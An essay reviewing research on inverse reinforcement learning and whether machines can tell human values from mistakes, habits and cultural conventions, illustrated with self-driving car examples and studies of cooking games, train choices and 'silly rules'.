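Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an action reflects a value, a mistake or a habit. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. The planner includes everything that affects how well a person pursues her aims, including false beliefs and forgetfulness.

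### Four explanations of one speeding driver

Suppose a driver does 85 miles an hour every morning on a motorway with a limit of 70, and the extra speed adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash to each trip. The table gives four explanations for the speeding, with invented numbers. Driving at the limit scores zero.

| Explanation | Value of going faster | Value of a crash | Added risk, as she sees it | Score for speeding | What she picks |
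|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves speed | +4 | −20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | +2 | the higher score |
| She misjudges the risk | +1 | −20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | +0.8 | the higher score |
| She hates speed but is perfectly anti-rational | −4 | +20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2 | the lower score |
| She acts from pure habit | anything | anything | anything | anything | 85, whatever the score |

All four drivers produce the same recording, but they need different things from a self-driving car. The first would want it to do 85. The second would be better off at 70, because speeding scores −1 once she counts the true risk. The third wants to drive slowly and to crash, but always does the opposite of what she wants. Her reward function is the exact negative of the first driver's and she always picks the worst option, so the two would drive identically on every road. No recording can therefore rule her out,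 even though nobody would believe this about a real person.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong first prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy, like the driver of pure habit, so the reward can be anything.

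They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more recordings wouldn't help. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell noticed. Observing people in enough different environments would remove most of that ambiguity if they always chose optimally, but it may not remove any if the planner is unknown. Even the head-on emergency separates a convention from a shared preference only if the drivers are trying to get what they want.

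Whatever a machine decides to do for the driver, her behaviour fits at least one reward function under which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The anti-rational driver looks like a needlessly complicated theory, so one might tell the learner to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of something. A short loop can print a million zeros, so they are simple by this measure, unlike a million random digits.

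Their second result is that the simplest pairs of planner and reward include absurd ones. The argument has three steps:

1. Running any pair that fits the driver produces her policy. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a line or two added, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One is pure habit with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a driver who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and whose reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both halves of that pair gives a third. Each needs only the policy and a few extra lines.
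3. A reasonable pair needs more. It has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also adds very little to a program's length. A learner therefore can't use simplicity even to determine whether the driver wants to avoid crashes or to have them.

The third step is a conjecture that Mindermann and Armstrong argue for but do not prove. They point out that human errors are oddly specific. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would have to include many details like this. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest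 program, but they would have to know the reasonable pair already.

The obvious fixes don't work either. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* show that the absurd pairs remain even if a program's running time also counts against it. Limiting the complexity of only the reward fails too, because pure habit has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the driver who likes whatever she does has a very simple planner.

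*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the problem as one of information, since a reward and a planner together contain more of it than the behaviour they produce. The paper also assumes that anyone who knew both the planner and the behaviour could deduce the reward. This seems too optimistic, because knowing that a driver acts purely from habit reveals nothing about what she wants.

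### Crashes are easier to interpret than customs

A thousand recordings of drivers avoiding a crash fit people who hate crashing and drive well, but they also fit people who want to crash and always do the opposite of what they want. Abbeel and Ng's learning algorithm inferred from two minutes of driving that their "nasty" driver wanted to hit other cars, but the same driving would also fit someone who hated hitting cars and steered very badly.

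So a learner can infer that drivers want to avoid crashes only if it assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. That assumption seems sound for crashes, because avoiding them takes constant skilled correction, whereas a driver who wanted to crash could do it in seconds. Drivers also find out quickly and painfully when they fail to avoid one. But this is prior knowledge about people that the learner can't get from the recordings.

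The assumption is less safe for inferring how *much* people dislike crashing. Going faster is worth 1 point to the driver who underestimates the risk. If a learner is given that value and assumes that she sees the true risk, it will infer a crash penalty below 10,000 points, when her real penalty is 20,000. The learner would correctly infer that she dislikes crashes, but a car built on its estimate would take risks she would reject if she understood them.

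Many customs give drivers far less feedback. A driver who signals on an empty road at night may value signalling, may worry about a cyclist she can't see, or may signal out of habit whenever she changes lanes. Nothing happens if the signal is pointless, so she has no reason to notice or stop. Drivers also condemn some things they admit to doing, which makes it even harder to treat a custom as a value.

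The side of the road is an exception among conventions because a driver who gets it wrong in traffic finds out at once, though on an empty road she may not. A British tourist who pulls out of a French car park onto the left side of the road has made a mistake out of habit, but a learner that assumes drivers are competent will infer that she likes driving on the left in France. The interpretation of her behaviour should depend on how soon she would discover a mistake, which only partly matches the division between shared preferences and conventions.

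People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study by Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A learner may therefore need one culture's idea of reasonable behaviour before it can tell which customs people value. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect learners to do worse on customs than on shared preferences, but it doesn't apply to a system that only has to reproduce the driving.

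### When the model of the driver is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers using IRL choose a planner in advance. They usually assume that people act optimally or, as in maximum-entropy IRL, make random errors. Real people don't fit either model exactly, so the learner's model of them is *misspecified*.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how much harm this can do. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. They call a distance of 0.5 very large, and find that tiny errors in any of three assumptions can produce an error at least about that large:

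- what the person does in each situation
- how much she discounts the future
- how her actions change the situation, such as how fast the car slows when she brakes.

A slight error in recordings of behaviour could make a learner confuse opposite preferences. Under the maximum-entropy model, a driver who prefers speeding by 0.001 points speeds 50.025% of the time, while one who prefers keeping to the limit by the same amount speeds 49.975% of the time.

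The effect of the discount is less obvious. Suppose a learner assumes that a driver discounts the future by 2% per moment, but the true figure is 1%. The learner could return a reward function that gives 980 points for entering the left lane, subtracts 20 for each moment spent there and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. At a 2% discount, these amounts cancel exactly however long the driver stays, so they don't affect how well the reward function fits the recordings. At 1% they don't cancel, and a driver who leaves the lane after 100 moments loses about 634 points. The reward function then implies a strong dislike of the left lane, for which the recordings give no evidence. Multiplying all the amounts by ten would fit the recordings equally well and make the dislike ten times as strong.

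These are worst cases, and many learners couldn't return such a strange reward. For instance, if a learner's only lane feature were the share of time spent in each lane, it couldn't represent rewards for entering and leaving a lane. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in this way, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain.

In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong guess about how randomly people behave does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds this, and gives a more hopeful result for people who are slightly mistaken. The reward it learns carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own slightly wrong reward would. But this result assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate show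 that this assumption can fail even when the behaviour is close to what the model predicts.

### Learning how people go wrong

One reply is to build a model of human errors into the learner. If people tend to underestimate the risk of speeding, the learner can then correct for it. But it is hard to pick the right error to model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, cite a 2017 warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that the wrong choice can lead to arbitrarily bad results. They give the example of a student who keeps working late on a paper. A learner that wrongly attributes this to a bias toward short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys the late nights, and a machine trying to help her would then delete the draft so that she could write it again.

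Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids looking for rewards, including some who were short-sighted or overconfident. The table shows results for the kind who sets out for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way. The middle column gives the share of the possible reward that an agent earned by acting on what the learner inferred.

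| What the learner assumed | Reward earned | Actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| People choose optimally | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| People make random errors | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Nothing, but it knew the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| People are close to optimal, with errors to be learned | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Nothing | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The learner with no assumptions predicted people's behaviour best but was the worst at inferring what they wanted. It earned the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the reward it inferred had almost nothing to do with them. One would expect this if it had found something like the planner of pure habit. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a learner has correctly inferred what people want. For example, a commuter may spend 55 minutes of every hour's drive in a traffic jam, and a model based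 on the false assumption that she loves traffic jams will still predict most of her drive correctly.

The fourth row is more encouraging. Averaged over all twelve kinds, assuming that people are close to optimal and learning the rest earned 86%, compared with 80% for assuming random errors and 67% for assuming no errors. The gain is modest, and Shah and colleagues found that their neural network's approximate planning could lower the score by more than this. The simulated people also kept the same bias in every task, whereas a real driver may be overconfident about speed and timid about merging.

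A driver's errors may also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and models her as still learning. This would suit recordings of new drivers, who stall and brake late for reasons that have little to do with their values.

### Evidence from outside the recording

Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Some apparent mistakes come from gaps in the recording. A driver filmed from a drone may brake on an empty street because she has seen a ball roll out between two parked cars. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make a person's actions look optimal. It focuses mainly on settings such as healthcare, where a doctor may have noticed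 something that nobody wrote down. The method can suggest that information is missing, but finding a small change that would explain a driver's action doesn't prove that she saw anything.

A driver who rolls through a stop sign could also explain that she was in a hurry or hadn't noticed the sign. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a robot request further demonstrations aimed at what it may have misunderstood. Its learner assumes that the person wants the same things in the original and requested demonstrations but pays attention to different features in each. If the driver stops fully when asked to show how she handles stop signs, her earlier rolling stops may have been lapses, or she may be driving more carefully than usual because she was asked.

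Regret would also help distinguish a mistake from a preference. The tourist in France will probably swear and swerve back to the right, while someone who meant to drive on the left wouldn't. But to use this evidence, a learner has to assume that swearing expresses displeasure. If it assumes instead that the tourist is anti-rational, it will conclude that she swears because she doesn't want to.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers using a person's internal reasoning to infer their preferences. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect her cards to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better than hers. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.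 This works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

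### A reward that is good enough for one job

A car maker may need only a reward function that produces acceptable driving on the roads where the car will operate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a learned reward can work in new environments without being fully identified, if the learner has seen environments that differ enough in how actions change the situation. Differences in roads and weather might be enough. But such a guarantee needs a model of how the drivers choose, so it doesn't help if the learner mistakes an error for a preference.

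The designer can also settle part of the question by hand. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, does this for data from drivers with mixed social attitudes. The idea is that the learner picks up common driving skills from all of them while the designer chooses how considerate the car should be. It minimizes

L = L_IQ + E[ (r − λ × (cos α × r_own + sin α × r_social))² ]

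L_IQ is the loss from IQ-Learn, an existing IRL method, and fits the learned reward *r* to all the recordings. The second term pulls *r* towards the designer's choice, and λ controls how strongly. r_own covers the car's progress, speed and collisions, while r_social rewards slowing down for others and penalizes forcing them to brake. The angle α is much like the one Schwarting and colleagues estimated for each driver, but the designer sets it.

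Koev trained simulated drivers with egoistic (0°), prosocial (45°) and altruistic (90°) attitudes. The learner received equal amounts of driving data from each. On a small grid with one other car, the egoistic driver never waited, the prosocial driver waited for one step and the altruistic driver waited for four. On a larger grid with random traffic, the egoistic driver rushed through, the prosocial driver stopped when traffic was close, and the altruistic driver never crossed.

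The hardest test was a simulated junction without traffic lights. The measured angle in the table represents the attitude the car's driving actually showed.

| Attitude | Collided: demonstrators / learner | Arrived: demonstrators / learner | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic, 0° | 29% / 29% | 70% / 55% | 0° |
| Prosocial, 45° | 25% / 23% | 54% / 46% | 30° |
| Altruistic, 90° | 29% / 11% | 0% / 1% | 131° |

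Without the designer's term, the learner collided in 18% of drives, arrived in 24% and ran out of time in the rest. Adding the term changed how the car drove and brought it fairly close to its target for two of the three attitudes. The altruistic car was stationary 71% of the time and rarely arrived.

The evidence that the car learned common skills from everyone is weaker. Koev points out that the prosocial car collided slightly less often than the prosocial demonstrators, and attributes this to the cautious driving in the altruistic data. But the difference of 2 percentage points is within the margin of error, and the altruistic demonstrators collided in 29% of drives. One could test the explanation by training the same car only on prosocial drivers and seeing whether it collides more.

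The learner also had a good deal of help, because the designer's term uses the same two rewards that trained the demonstrators. The reward r_own includes a collision penalty set by hand, so the designer again supplied the aversion to crashes.

Koev treats different driving styles as legitimate preferences, not as errors to filter out. This was correct for the simulated drivers, which were trained to have those preferences. In recordings of real traffic, some apparently egoistic drivers would have misjudged a gap, and the method would treat their mistakes as an egoistic attitude.

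## Proposals to separate shared human values from cultural ones

A machine needs some assumptions about people before it can tell a value from a habit. One proposal is to build in what all humans share and let the machine learn the rest. Another is to build in as little as possible and let each community teach the machine its own values.

### Starting from what mammals share

Sarma and Hay make the first proposal, and their case is strongest for a machine that acts while it is still learning. They give the example of a domestic robot that has learned that a pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it, and so might serve it for dinner. Months of watching the family would probably correct the robot, but it could kill the pet before then. A robot designed from the start to assume that people get attached to animals would need fewer examples and would do less harm while it learned.

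A good starting assumption can reduce the number of observations a learner needs. When a learner estimates how often people follow a rule, it can treat its assumption as a set of imaginary observations, as in the earlier table of compliance rates. If it starts with one imaginary driver who avoids a pedestrian and one who doesn't, it has to watch 98 real drivers avoid pedestrians before it estimates that 99% of drivers do. If it starts with 99 who do and one who doesn't, its estimate is 99% before it observes any real drivers.

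A wrong assumption slows learning as much as a right one speeds it up. A learner that starts with 99 imaginary drivers keeping right and one keeping left has to see 98 British drivers keeping left before it rates the two sides as equally likely. It therefore makes sense to start with strong assumptions only about what holds everywhere.

Sarma and Hay base their account of the values all humans share on the work of neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and psychotherapist Lucy Biven, who list seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mostly on old structures deep in the brain. The brain's outer layer, which does most of the thinking, differs more between species. The machine Sarma and Hay propose would combine the mammalian emotions with its own way of thinking.

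They don't claim that these seven systems account for all human values. The machine would learn customs by observation, much as a child learns the rituals around food without living through the history that produced them. But they expect that some customs may not last. A family that escapes a war zone can drop habits it needed there, and a machine that solved major problems in food or energy production might make other habits unnecessary.

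They also suspect that many apparent conflicts between cultures are conflicts between *positions*, not values. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may like spices and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Keeping left and keeping right are also opposite positions, but people hold both because they want to pass safely.

However, the list of seven systems includes rage, which is a problem for the proposal. A driver who speeds up to punish someone for cutting in is acting on an emotion that mammals share, but few people would want a car to act on it. The designers would have to decide which shared emotions a car should act on, and they can't get that answer from neuroscience.

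Care is also too narrow for what a car needs. Sarma and Hay describe it as tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring, but most pedestrians are strangers to the driver. Nearly everyone wants to avoid running over a stranger, but a preference can be universal among people without being mammalian, and this one may owe as much to human thought and upbringing as to anything we share with other mammals.

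Sarma and Hay suggest an experiment but do not run it. Researchers could apply IRL to large collections of video and compare the goals it infers from humans, other mammals and different human cultures. They would still need an assumption about how competently a dog, for example, pursues its goals, for the same reason that a learner needs one about drivers.

### Learning from the community instead

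*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that a universal moral code for AI is difficult or even impossible to construct because cultures differ about what is moral. It proposes that a machine should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child does. The journal version, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), says only that a universal code is challenging.

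They tested the idea on 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, controlling a chef who had 60 seconds to cook and deliver onion soups. Each soup took three onions and earned 10 points. A second chef had to walk further for onions and called for help whenever it passed a counter between the two kitchens. Participants could leave an onion on the counter for it, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup. Participants didn't know a computer controlled the second chef.

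In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then fitted a reward function to each group using maximum-entropy IRL. For comparison, they fitted one to recordings in which the player always shared and another to recordings in which the player never did.

| Recordings used | Value of the other chef having an onion | Value of onions in one's own pot |
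|---|---|---|
| Never shared | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Always shared | 1 | 1 |

The same method thus recovered both a shared goal and a difference between the groups, which counts against the idea that IRL fails on anything cultural. But the shared goal came from the rules of the game, and helping isn't a convention like driving on the left. The preprint describes altruism as desirable in all cultures. Sarma and Hay could therefore accept the result and say that both groups have the same preference but differ in its strength.

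The difference between the groups is also small compared with the differences within them. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time. According to the preprint, ethnic group, gender, age and politics together explain only 8% of the variation in sharing. A machine that applied the group's reward function to every Latino person would often be wrong about individuals.

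Some of the difference the IRL method learned between the ethnic groups may be due to gender. Men shared more than women in the first round, and women made up 78% of the White group but 52% of the Latino group. The difference between the ethnic groups remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but the IRL method learned from the recordings without that adjustment.

Sharing also depended on how participants had just been treated. In the second round, they moved to the harder kitchen, where the computer helped half of them. Those who got help shared significantly more in the third round, while the others shared about as much as before. The learner had data from only the first round, so it couldn't distinguish a consistent wish to help from a readiness to return favours, which would lead to quite different behaviour among selfish people.

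### Did the learned values carry over?

Oliveira and colleagues tested the learned reward functions in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in some kitchens and more in others. In every kitchen, the reward function learned from Latino participants assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the one learned from White participants.

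They then moved to a game about money, in which one AI agent starts with 5 units and another with 2. Both pay expenses at every step, and the first agent usually receives a much larger salary. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. It donated more often with the reward function from Latino participants than with the one from White participants.

This second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" in the first game corresponds to "the other agent has money" in the second. The two agents then differed only in how much they valued the other agent's having money (0.27 versus 0.08), so it isn't surprising that the agent with the higher value gave more away. No people played the donation game, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that real participants might not behave as their agents did. They cite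 a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researchers framed it as a local form of gift-giving.

A machine that learns from its community can also learn the community's prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filters that monitor what the machine learns and does, and block behaviour that is discriminatory or illegal. Such a filter needs a standard that the machine didn't learn from watching people. A filter based on local law would enforce that law even where it is unjust, while any broader standard would bring back part of the universal code.

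### Several value systems in one society

Both proposals have to decide whose behaviour to learn from, and a single average can describe a divided society badly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, give a society several sets of weights instead. Everyone shares the same idea of what each value means, but groups differ in how much each value matters to them. For a train journey, the score is

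score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × cheapness + w₃ × comfort

The method learns how well each route serves the three values and gives each group its own weights on those values, which add up to 1. It assigns every traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices, refits the weights, and repeats. It also tries to keep the groups distinct.

The researchers used data from 388 travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The table shows averages over ten runs with three groups.

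| Group | Travellers | Largest weight | Choices that fit the group's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 on comfort | 86.5% |
| Speed | 88 | 0.70 on speed | 79.7% |
| Cheapness | 38 | 0.89 on cheapness | 81.6% |

Together the three sets of weights fit 84.5% of choices, a modest gain over the 80.7% fit by a single set. A model that ignored the three named values fit about 96%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because they want weights that a person can read.

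Even so, it isn't clear what "comfort" means here. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of comparisons the two criteria didn't agree, and the learner could rate either route as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that it may have used this flexibility when it fitted a single set of weights, which put almost everything on comfort. If so, the apparent preference for comfort may partly reflect the learner rating whichever routes people chose as more comfortable.

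The groups also seem to reflect the type of trip more than the type of person. Business travellers made up 23% of the speed group but only 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cheapness group as overall. The same person may pay extra for a fast train to a meeting and take a cheap one to the shops. A learner that treated these groups as cultures would be mistaking a response to circumstances for a lasting trait, as it would if it judged a driver's character by a pushy merge.

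Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what a value means. For example, drivers in some places flash their headlights to mean "you go first", while drivers elsewhere mean "I'm coming through". Two groups that care equally about courtesy would judge the same flash in opposite ways, and changing the weight on courtesy wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

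Separate weights also suit some preferences better than others. A self-driving car can brake more gently for a passenger who likes comfort, but it can't let each passenger choose which side of the road to drive on, because all drivers on a road must follow the same convention.

### How children tell morality from convention

So far, the designers have decided for themselves which values are shared. Psychologists have tried to find out where ordinary people draw the line. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), Elliot Turiel argued that people distinguish *moral* rules, such as not hitting others, from *conventional* ones, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. He and his colleagues looked for several differences:

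- A moral rule holds even if the people in charge allow someone to break it, while a conventional rule lapses if they do.
- A moral rule applies everywhere, but a conventional one can differ from place to place.
- People explain moral rules by pointing to harm, fairness or rights, and conventional ones by pointing to authority, custom or good order.
- People usually consider it more serious to break a moral rule.

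In a typical study, an interviewer asks a child whether hitting would be all right at a school where the teacher allowed it. Children usually say no, but they are much more willing to accept wearing pyjamas to a school where the teacher allows it. Judith Smetana found signs of the distinction in preschool children. Larry Nucci asked Amish children about a world in which God had made no rule against working on Sunday, and they generally said Sunday work would then be fine. Most still thought hitting would be wrong even if God had made no rule against it.

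If this is right, a learner could sort driving rules by asking people the same kind of question. It could ask whether it would be all right to keep left in France if the government changed the law and everyone switched, and most people would presumably say yes. Almost nobody would say it was all right to drive into pedestrians if the law allowed it. The answers would let the learner distinguish two rules that it couldn't tell apart using recordings from a single country.

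Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, challenged the evidence because most studies had used playground harms. In an online survey, they asked adults about less familiar cases. Respondents were much more likely to accept a ship's officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened three hundred years ago than if it happened today. When military instructors physically abused trainees to prepare them for capture, far more respondents accepted it if the authorities had approved it. The harm was the same in both versions of each case, yet many people treated the rule against it as dependent on when it happened or whether the authorities had approved it.

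Defenders of the distinction can reply that the circumstances changed what respondents thought about the harm. Respondents may have believed that the trainees needed the training, or that a ship in 1700 couldn't keep order any other way. On this view, people apply Turiel's distinction to *unjustified* harm, and authority can affect what counts as justified. This seems plausible, but it makes the test less useful to a machine, because interpreting people's answers would first require knowing what they consider justified.

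Driving has many rules of the kind Kelly and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a council raises the speed limit outside a school from 20 to 30 miles an hour. Many drivers who thought it wrong to drive at 30 there before the change will no longer think so, although a child who steps out is in just as much danger. By Turiel's test, these drivers treat the limit as a convention, even though it exists to prevent harm.

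People may also follow a rule without knowing that it prevents harm. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes how some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize. They generally explain this as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, a vitamin that prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. A learner that asked them why they add ash would classify it as a convention, and a kitchen robot that then left it out could slowly make the family ill.

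### What a pointless rule can be for

Some customs have no such benefit, but Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that a learner shouldn't treat them as noise. They call a rule *important* if following it directly benefits someone else, as a speed limit does by making accidents less likely, and *silly* if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, as with many dress codes. They don't mean that such rules are silly to the people who follow them.

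They illustrate this with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An IRL system might work out which steps make an arrow fly and skip the others. But the one man who makes his arrows extra long and with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that skipped steps to make arrows efficiently would be breaking the group's rules.

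Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain such rules as a way for people to learn whether their group enforces its rules in general. They simulate a group of 100 members, some of whom always punish violations and some of whom never do. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. The victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if he breaks it. Obeying or breaking a silly rule doesn't change the victim's score.

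If a share θ of members are punishers, an important interaction is worth 2θ − 1 points to the victim on average. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of them punish. Nobody knows θ, so members estimate it from what they see, and anyone who concludes that membership isn't worthwhile leaves permanently. Silly rules create extra interactions in which members can observe bystanders without risking a point. If 90% of interactions concern silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders, on average, for every important interaction.

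Suppose θ is 0.6, so the group is worth staying in, but something has shaken the members' confidence. Each still guesses 60%, but with only two observations' worth of evidence. If the first bystander turns out not to be a punisher, the guess falls to 40%, and this happens to 40% of members. If members see ten bystanders before they reconsider, only about 17% end up with a guess below 50%. So the extra observations make members less likely to leave a good group because of one bad experience.

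The researchers ran 1,000 simulated groups for each setting. In every interaction, silly or not, punishers also signaled their willingness to punish, which slightly reduced their payoff.

| Situation | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|
| 60% punish, and members are confident of it | groups shrink and collapse more often |
| 60% punish, but members have become unsure | groups survive better, if signalling is cheap |
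| Only 40% punish, and members are unsure | groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In the second situation, around three quarters of the groups with 90% silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also count the quick collapse in the third situation as a benefit, because members of such a group are better off leaving.

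Silly rules help only when people have something to learn from them. The first situation shows their drawback. A punisher loses 0.02 points per signal, so ten signals take away 0.2 points, which is all that a victim gains on average from one important interaction.

Köster and colleagues found a similar benefit with simulated foragers that learned by trial and error. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the effect came so late that foragers without any rules never learned to avoid it. When the poisonous berry was taboo and foragers could punish anyone who ate it, they learned to eat less of it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them avoid the poison even better, apparently because it gave them more practice at punishing and being punished. However, the group earned more with the second taboo only in the middle of training. The researchers supplied the taboos and a reward for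 enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't show where such rules come from.

Both simulations assume that people enforce silly rules and important ones alike, but drivers don't seem to. Most of the Connecticut drivers rolled through stop signs, which doesn't mean that most of them run red lights. Where people enforce the two kinds of rule separately, seeing whether they enforce a silly rule reveals little about whether they enforce an important one.

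### What a learner loses by ignoring the difference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two errors a learner could make if it doesn't distinguish important rules from silly ones. It could expect all rules to vary equally between places, and so be too confident of finding the same dress code abroad and not confident enough of finding rules against speeding. It could also give all rules equal weight. This works as long as the learner can follow them all, but when it can't, it should compromise on the silly ones first.

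The rule about which side of the road to drive on does not fit the first point well. Keeping right is important by their definition, because oncoming drivers benefit directly when someone does it. They expect important rules to vary only for some causal reason, but countries differ on this one largely by historical accident, and it would count as a convention under Turiel's test. A learner trained where people keep right would drive on the wrong side in Britain if it assumed that important rules are the same everywhere.

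Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what would happen if large numbers of self-driving cars ignored the silly rules of the road. One such rule is that a driver waves to thank someone for letting her in. The wave doesn't make anyone safer, but it may reassure the other driver that people still notice courtesy. If half the cars never waved, people might conclude that courtesy had declined and stop letting others in. The researchers leave the question open, and their model can't settle it, because a missing wave from a machine may not change what people believe about one another.

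### When a custom conflicts with a shared preference

In many American states, cars in a funeral procession may follow the hearse through a red light, and other drivers are expected to wait. Suppose a self-driving car is fifth in the procession and a van is approaching on the cross street without slowing down. The car should follow the others by custom, but everyone involved wants to avoid a crash.

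Sarma and Hay's learner would start with the fear of injury and stop. It might also look for the value behind the custom, presumably that the mourners arrive together, and ask the cars ahead to wait on the other side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' learner would also stop, because it puts the important rule first, but it would follow the hearse if the cross street were empty. The ranked rules at nuTonomy would give the same result. Oliveira and colleagues' learner would copy local drivers, most of whom would probably stop for the van too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method could show that mourners and van drivers weigh the matter differently, but it could not determine whose weights the car should use.

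The views differ more when the danger is small each time. Suppose drivers in a town routinely pass cyclists with half a metre to spare. On most days nobody gets hurt, and a driver who hangs back gets honked at. A learner that copies the community would pass just as closely, and a filter would stop it only if the law set a minimum distance. A learner that starts from the shared wish not to get hurt would leave more room despite the honking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' distinction also supports leaving more room, since this directly benefits the cyclist even if the town punishes drivers for it.

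Leaving more room seems right here, because the cyclists bear the risk and never agreed to the custom. Overriding a custom whose purpose nobody can explain would be harder to justify, because it might be pointless or it might protect people, as cooking maize with ash does. The learner should find out what happens to people who don't follow such a custom before dropping it, and should keep following it in the meantime if doing so is little trouble.
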